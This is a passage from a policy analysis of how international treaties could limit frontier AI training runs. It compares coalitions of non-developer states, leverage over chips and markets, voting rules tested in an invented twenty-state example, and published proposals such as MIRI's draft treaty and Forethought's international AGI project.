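Non-developer states could copy any of these treaties for AI. The General Assembly could vote to hold a conference, and the conference could adopt by a two-thirds majority a ban on training runs above 10^25 operations. The ban would not apply in the United States or China.

A rough calculation shows how much that matters:

reduction in world training = coverage × average cut among members

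If training were divided like the largest AI supercomputers, with about 75 per cent in the United States and 15 per cent in China, a treaty among all the other countries would cover 10 per cent of it. Even if those countries stopped training altogether, the world total would fall by only that much. A treaty that included both the United States and China and cut training by 11 per cent would achieve more.

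This overstates the strict treaty's effect, because most of the computing power outside the two countries does not train frontier models, and companies could move the little that does to the United States. A percentage cut is also the wrong measure for a ban meant to prevent even one catastrophic system, because a single outsider could build one.

Stigma would probably help an AI treaty less than it helped the ban on landmines. Photographs of injured children turned people against landmines, and investigators can often identify a mine's manufacturer from a fragment. A training run looks like any other work in a data centre, and it may produce a popular assistant that people in the treaty's member states use every day. A visible disaster could change that, but the mine ban came after mines had maimed people for decades, and an AI limit is meant to take effect before a disaster happens.

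### What the members could withhold

The calculation changes if the members control something that developers need. Suppose companies with half of the American computing power agreed to follow the treaty everywhere to keep access to its members' markets. Coverage would rise from 10 to 47.5 per cent. No state could achieve this by signing alone, so which states joined would matter far more than how many.

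Chip-making equipment is the strongest candidate for a treaty made without the states that object. The most advanced AI chips require lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML can make. Japan supplies other essential equipment and materials, and South Korea makes most of the specialised memory. A treaty that included those three countries could in principle slow the growth of computing power everywhere. It would work slowly, because chips already in data centres would keep running and chipmakers would keep the machines they had. They would, however, need ASML's help to maintain those machines.

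Restricting these sales is harder politically than technically. ASML's machines contain American components, which gives the United States a say over where they are sold, and all three countries rely on the United States for their defence. The Netherlands has restricted sales to China since 2019 under American pressure, but it would find it far harder to restrict sales to chipmakers that supply American companies. Sales restrictions therefore work best against China, which already faces export controls, but the Chinese government would see a treaty that used them only against China as a continuation of American policy. Taiwan, which makes most of the advanced chips, is not a UN member and probably could not sign the treaty.

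Access to customers is easier to use as leverage, and the European Union has the most to offer. Members could refuse any model whose developer had broken the limit during training, wherever the training took place. This would put pressure on companies directly, without their governments' consent. But it would not affect models that a company kept for its own research, and the most dangerous systems may be ones that a company never sells. A company could also withdraw from the market, leaving voters to complain that they can't use the newest models. A small country making this threat alone would have little effect, so in this case additional members would make the treaty stronger.

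Some non-developer states also have sites for data centres. Norway and the United Arab Emirates, which both signed the Call for Control, have attracted large AI projects with cheap energy, and they could allow construction only if developers respect a limit. But a developer that dislikes the condition can build in another country with spare electricity. Control over sites would give a treaty real influence only if most of the attractive host countries joined, or if power shortages left American companies with nowhere else to build.

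The three levers also belong to different countries. A treaty among the Netherlands, the other EU members, Japan, South Korea and the main data-centre hosts would have perhaps 35 parties and considerable influence. The remaining 150 or so states would add legitimacy and some customers, but few could withhold anything that would matter to a developer. Under majority rule, they could still outvote the 35 and set a limit so strict that the countries with leverage would refuse to enforce it.

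## When adding states tightens or loosens a limit

Whether adding a country loosens an AI limit depends on who is already negotiating, how they decide, and where companies train frontier models. An example with twenty states combines these factors, using the earlier scale from 0 (no limit) to 10 (a complete ban).

In this invented example, a higher number means a stricter limit. One developer state will accept at most 3 and another at most 5. Twelve non-developer states, the strict twelve, will accept anything up to 8. Six more, the reluctant six, will accept no more than 2 because they fear that a stricter limit would cut them off from new models or chips. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that such worries have made even middle powers less keen on strict governance.

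Suppose also that the developer at 3 hosts 75 per cent of frontier training and the developer at 5 hosts 15 per cent, roughly the American and Chinese shares of the largest AI supercomputers. The strict twelve host 7 per cent between them, and the reluctant six host 3 per cent.

### Strictness and coverage together

The table assumes that a state stays out of any agreement stricter than its maximum.

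| Who decides, and how | Strictest limit that can pass | States that join | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two developers, by consensus | 3 | 2 | 90% |
| The developers and the strict twelve, by consensus | 3 | 14 | 97% |
| All twenty, by consensus | 2 | 20 | 100% |
| All twenty, by a two-thirds vote | 3 | 14 | 97% |
| All twenty, by a simple majority | 8 | 12 | 7% |

A two-thirds vote requires 14 of the twenty states. The two developers and the strict twelve together have exactly 14 votes for a limit of 3. The developer at 3 votes against any higher limit, which leaves the proposal one vote short. A simple majority requires only 11 votes, so the strict twelve can pass a limit of 8 by themselves, but neither developer has to join.

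Under consensus, adding the twelve strict states doesn't tighten the limit, but it raises coverage from 90 to 97 per cent, which leaves companies fewer places to move their training. Adding the six reluctant states raises coverage from 97 to 100 per cent but makes the limit one point less strict. The extra coverage probably doesn't justify the weaker limit for a duty to test models. It might for a ban on one catastrophic kind of system, because a single country outside the ban could build it, provided that a limit of 2 still rules the system out.

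### Changing one number at a time

Each row below changes one thing in the original example and gives the strictest limit that can then pass.

| Change | Developers, with or without the strict twelve, by consensus | All, by consensus | All, by two-thirds | All, by simple majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| The developer at 3 accepts only 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| The developer at 3 accepts 5 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
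| All of the reluctant six accept 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| One of the reluctant six accepts 8 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| The strict twelve accept only 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Two more reluctant states take part | 3 | 2 | 2 | 8 |

Under consensus, the lowest maximum sets the limit, so persuading five of the six reluctant states has no effect until the sixth agrees. Under a two-thirds vote, persuading just one of them can raise the limit from 3 to 5, because that state, the twelve strict states and the developer at 5 together have 14 votes. But the developer at 3 could then stay out, reducing coverage from 97 per cent to less than a quarter, which might well outweigh the benefit of the higher limit.

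The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes the American rejection of global controls, so the row in which one developer accepts only 0 is probably closest to the present. The reluctant six affect the limit only when both developers will accept more than 2.

The table leaves out the loosest limit that the strict twelve would sign. If the twelve preferred no agreement to anything below 2.5, talks among all twenty would fail, but the developers and the twelve could still agree on 3. An agreement without the reluctant six would leave much more frontier training uncovered if they hosted a fifth of the world's total, as a group of energy-rich countries with large data centres might one day.

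### How strict states can move a consensus

The figures above are the strictest limits that could pass, and the actual limit may be weaker. Governments can also change their minds about what they will accept. So strict states have some influence under consensus, even though their votes alone can't make a stricter limit pass.

Strict states can start by writing the first draft. Suppose the developer at 3 would tolerate 3 but would much prefer 1. If the draft opens at 3, that developer has to argue the number down in public, whereas if it opens at 1, the strict states have to argue it up. Natorski recounts that all of UNESCO's members adopted its 2021 recommendation on AI ethics despite strong opposition from Russia, Iran and others, although that text was easier to let through because it isn't binding. For an AI limit, strict states would need to control the drafting, perhaps as co-chairs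 of the Global Dialogue's session in May 2027, and the Dialogue would need a mandate to negotiate a text. They would also need a number they could defend. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by staff of the research institute MIRI, offers two, banning training runs above 10^24 operations and requiring inspectors' approval for those above 10^22. Developer states would certainly call both figures too low, since several existing models exceed the higher one.

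Isolating an objector could work on the reluctant six. If five of them accepted a limit of 3 in return for guaranteed access to models, the sixth would have to block the other nineteen governments alone. This would work only if the sixth needed the others' goodwill on something else. A developer would also have to help, because the strict twelve have few frontier models or chips to offer. Even then, the limit would rise only to 3, because the more reluctant developer would not accept a higher one.

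To get past 3, the other states have to change that developer's calculation, for instance by linking the limit to something it wants. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) models whether the leader in a two-player AI race would join a treaty. In a simplified version of that choice, an equal treaty is worth 1 to the leader, and both defeat and catastrophe are worth 0. Staying out is then worth:

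value of racing = chance of winning × value of winning × (1 − chance of catastrophe)

A leader in the AI race with an 80 per cent chance of winning, who values victory at 2 and puts the risk of catastrophe at 10 per cent, values racing at 1.44 and refuses a treaty worth 1. The leader would prefer the treaty if it came with concessions worth more than 0.44, or if evidence showed that the risk was really 40 per cent, which would lower the value of racing to 0.96. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models competition between superpowers, likewise finds that a moratorium on superintelligence is not necessarily against a state's own interest.

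Linkage works only if non-developer states have something a developer values enough to bargain for. Forethought, a research group, argues that the democratic middle powers do, because the United States needs their help to stay ahead of China. But this leverage comes from the race. If the United States and China agreed to slow down, the United States would need that help less, so its allies could more easily use this leverage to bring it into talks than to keep it in a treaty.

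Shared evidence affects the other part of the calculation, the estimated risk of catastrophe. A scientific review helped the small island states win the 1.5 °C goal, and the UN's scientific panel on AI could in principle do the same for an AI limit. The panel's scientists and the diplomats now work separately, but Finlay and Costa Rica's science minister want a formal channel from the panel into the Dialogue's negotiations before next May. The panel would also need to see companies' internal test results, because most frontier research is done in private, and to report before newer models made its findings obsolete. Most importantly, developer governments would have to believe the panel, and the United States voted against appointing its members. Chatham House warns that trust in scientific institutions has fallen and that governments lack a shared way to settle disputes over evidence.

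Embarrassing a government for refusing seems the least promising way to persuade the United States, whose president has announced his refusal from the podium of the General Assembly. It might work better on China, which presents itself as a supporter of the UN. American voters could also punish a refusal. In a poll by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban, 64 per cent of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable.

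Strict states could also penalise those that refuse. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* proposes a treaty that would take effect once its members had at least 20 per cent of both world GDP and world population. Members would restrict trade in AI hardware and services with outsiders. If an outsider crossed agreed red lines in AI research, members would jointly impose sanctions, then embargoes and eventually full economic isolation. In extreme cases, the proposal would let members claim a right of self-defence.

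For this to work, the members would have to withstand years of retaliation, and a superpower could offer each of them a private deal to leave. According to the proposal itself, economic isolation may also fail to stop a superpower that believes superintelligence is within reach. An AI disaster might change governments' minds faster than any of this. Chatham House thinks binding rules may come only in a crisis, when doing nothing has become clearly worse than cooperating, and wants governments to prepare their options beforehand.

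### Few states or all of them?

Scholars and institutes disagree about whether to begin with the states that matter most or with every state. The best argument for a small group is that an AI limit needs frequent amendments, and MIRI's draft maintains that an agreement stays flexible when few parties have to approve them. *International Agreements on AI Safety* also notes that, according to some proposals, a treaty between two states is more feasible in the short term. Tech Policy Press' *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (2026) quotes Annalena Baerbock, then president of the UN General Assembly, who told the Geneva meeting that agreement among 193 members is "almost impossible".

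Supporters of a universal agreement answer that a limit set by a few countries will lack legitimacy, so others will have little reason to comply. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In*, the Dialogue's backers value it mainly for its legitimacy, since only the UN lets every country take part. GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026), from a Berlin research institute, raises the same problem about the Council of Europe's AI convention, which a fairly narrow range of like-minded states negotiated without China.

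Small-group plans require a lot from other countries, which strengthens the argument about compliance. Under MIRI's draft, each member would have 120 days to find every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors and move it into a facility open to inspectors. A government that had no part in writing the rule might do that slowly or badly. MIRI's staff agree that a halt must eventually extend to all countries. They estimate that an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a joint pause by the United States and China without global enforcement would probably last a couple of years before someone else caught up.

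MIRI argues that the coalition can start without everyone, because states controlling advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing could stop others from building superintelligence even if some countries never joined. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a precedent for an unequal treaty that nearly all states joined. A committee of eighteen nations negotiated it, and it now has 191 parties, although it lets only five countries keep nuclear weapons. But it offered the others peaceful nuclear technology in return, and India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea still built weapons outside it, which would be too many exceptions for a ban on a system that could cause a global catastrophe.

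Legitimacy is therefore a good reason to give other countries a voice and a share of the benefits, but a weaker reason to give each of them a veto, which would lower the limit to 2 in the example. A universal forum may not give weak states much of a voice anyway. Schoemaker (2026) argues in *The Politics of Inevitability* that competing American, Chinese and UN models all narrow the choices of countries with little capacity of their own.

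Several institutes prefer something in between. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) suggests that smaller coalitions linked to the UN process could prevent gridlock. Wyckoff (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, favours a network of bodies, each with as many participants as its task needs, over a single central body. The Bennett School (2026) at Cambridge argues that regional governance works better than universal frameworks. Like any other group, a network or region that limits frontier training will cover little of it unless the developers belong to the group.

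### A small group that admits others on fixed terms

In MIRI's draft, the United States and China would form an Executive Council that decides by consensus and could later expand. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents the draft as an agreement between the two countries that other nations would join afterwards.

In the twenty-state example, the developers would agree on 3 and offer everyone the same terms. The strict twelve would join. The reluctant six would refuse if outsiders could carry on as before, but the draft denies non-members large clusters of AI chips. A government that opposed strict limits in open talks because it feared losing access would now lose access by staying out of the finished treaty. If that persuaded the six to join, the limit would stay at 3 with full coverage, which is better than any row in the first table.

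Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) applies a similar plan to a joint project to build AI that can do nearly all economically useful work. The founders would be the United States and eight allies, four of them important to the chip supply chain, and members would ban frontier training outside the project. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes, enough to settle most questions. Major decisions would require two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The nine founders together would hold 67 per cent of the votes, just enough to reach two-thirds without other members.

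Forethought would give countries that stay outside the project but stop training frontier models cheap access to the project's models and a share of its equity, an offer the reluctant six might want. It considers its plan more feasible than a UN-led project, but less legitimate and less likely to include China, and it concedes that the founding group is "unrepresentative and unjust". If China stayed out, it could continue as the second-largest developer without being bound by any limit the founders agreed.

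The most serious objection to a group of two, apart from legitimacy, is that it can loosen a limit as easily as tighten one. If only the United States and China have to agree to a change, and both decide a few years later that they want larger training runs, the twelve strict states can't stop them. Fixing the terms for new members doesn't prevent this, because the founders can rewrite those terms. The agreement could let the two countries tighten the limit alone but require wider consent to relax it, though they would probably ask for a looser initial limit in exchange.

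### A universal framework with a stricter protocol

A framework convention is a treaty that sets out general duties first and adds details in later agreements called protocols. *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (Villalobos and Maas, 2024) examines whether that design could suit AI. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, published by the Canadian think tank CIGI, would let a core group start the protocol on safety, though it should eventually apply to everyone. The Center on International Cooperation has proposed a single universal instrument with annexes that states negotiate separately, including one on evaluating frontier models.

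In the example, all twenty countries could sign a framework that set the limit at 2 and promised access to AI. The developers and the strict twelve could then add a protocol that set it at 3. The reluctant six would get a say and some of what they want, without holding back the others. A country could move from the framework to the protocol when it was ready, which is easier than joining a club that had excluded it.

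This works only if the framework lets a group adopt a protocol without everyone's approval. If protocols need consensus, the six reluctant members can block the limit of 3. The history of the climate convention, which lacks a voting rule, suggests that negotiators would have to settle this rule at the start, before anyone knew which protocol it would let through.

The main objection is that the strict part may attract only states with little to restrain. A framework does not oblige the developers to join a protocol, and having already signed one treaty gives them a respectable reason not to. The strict twelve could write a protocol at 8 that covers 7 per cent of frontier training, much as non-nuclear states banned nuclear weapons among themselves. Negotiating the framework could also take years, and companies would keep training in the meantime. Negotiating the protocol at the same time,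 with the developers present, would help, but the framework's supporters would then face most of the difficulties they had hoped to postpone.

### A limit that other states can reopen

The developers could instead set the limit themselves and give other members a right to demand a review. If triggering a review took a third of the members, a group of twenty would need seven, so the twelve strict members could reopen the limit but the six reluctant ones could not do so alone. The developers would have to respond with evidence, but they would still decide. The limit would start at 3 and rise only if a review persuaded the developer at 3 to accept more.

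MIRI's draft includes parts of this design, but not the right to demand a review. The Council may invite other members to join its debates and may share sensitive information with them, but it chooses whom to invite. The head of the treaty's technical body can change the computing thresholds immediately when waiting would be dangerous. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it, and either the United States or China can veto it. A stronger version would let a review tighten the limit for thirty days while the Council considered the evidence.

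Experts could also decide when to act. MacAskill (2026), in *Idea*, proposes that a panel decide when AI has crossed a threshold that marks the start of an explosive acceleration in its progress. The United States would then pause frontier development for a month and call an international convention. This arrangement is harder for a group of governments to abuse, but it depends on the panel recognizing the threshold in time and on the leading country keeping its promise when its lead is most valuable.

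A review right is attractive because the developers concede less than they would by giving other states a vote, while those states still get more than observer status. It also suits a limit that needs regular updating, because the other states can put the subject on the agenda. Critics could fairly reply that a right to ask questions is a poor substitute for a right to decide. The developers could hear the evidence and still keep the limit at 3, and after two or three such reviews the other states might stop enforcing the rules at home.

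The reviewers would also need to know what happens inside the companies. Chatham House argues that China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential models and training methods, and that the United States sees no reason to restrain its companies by treaty when it could regulate them at home. If both positions hold, reviewers would have to rely mostly on what the companies chose to publish.
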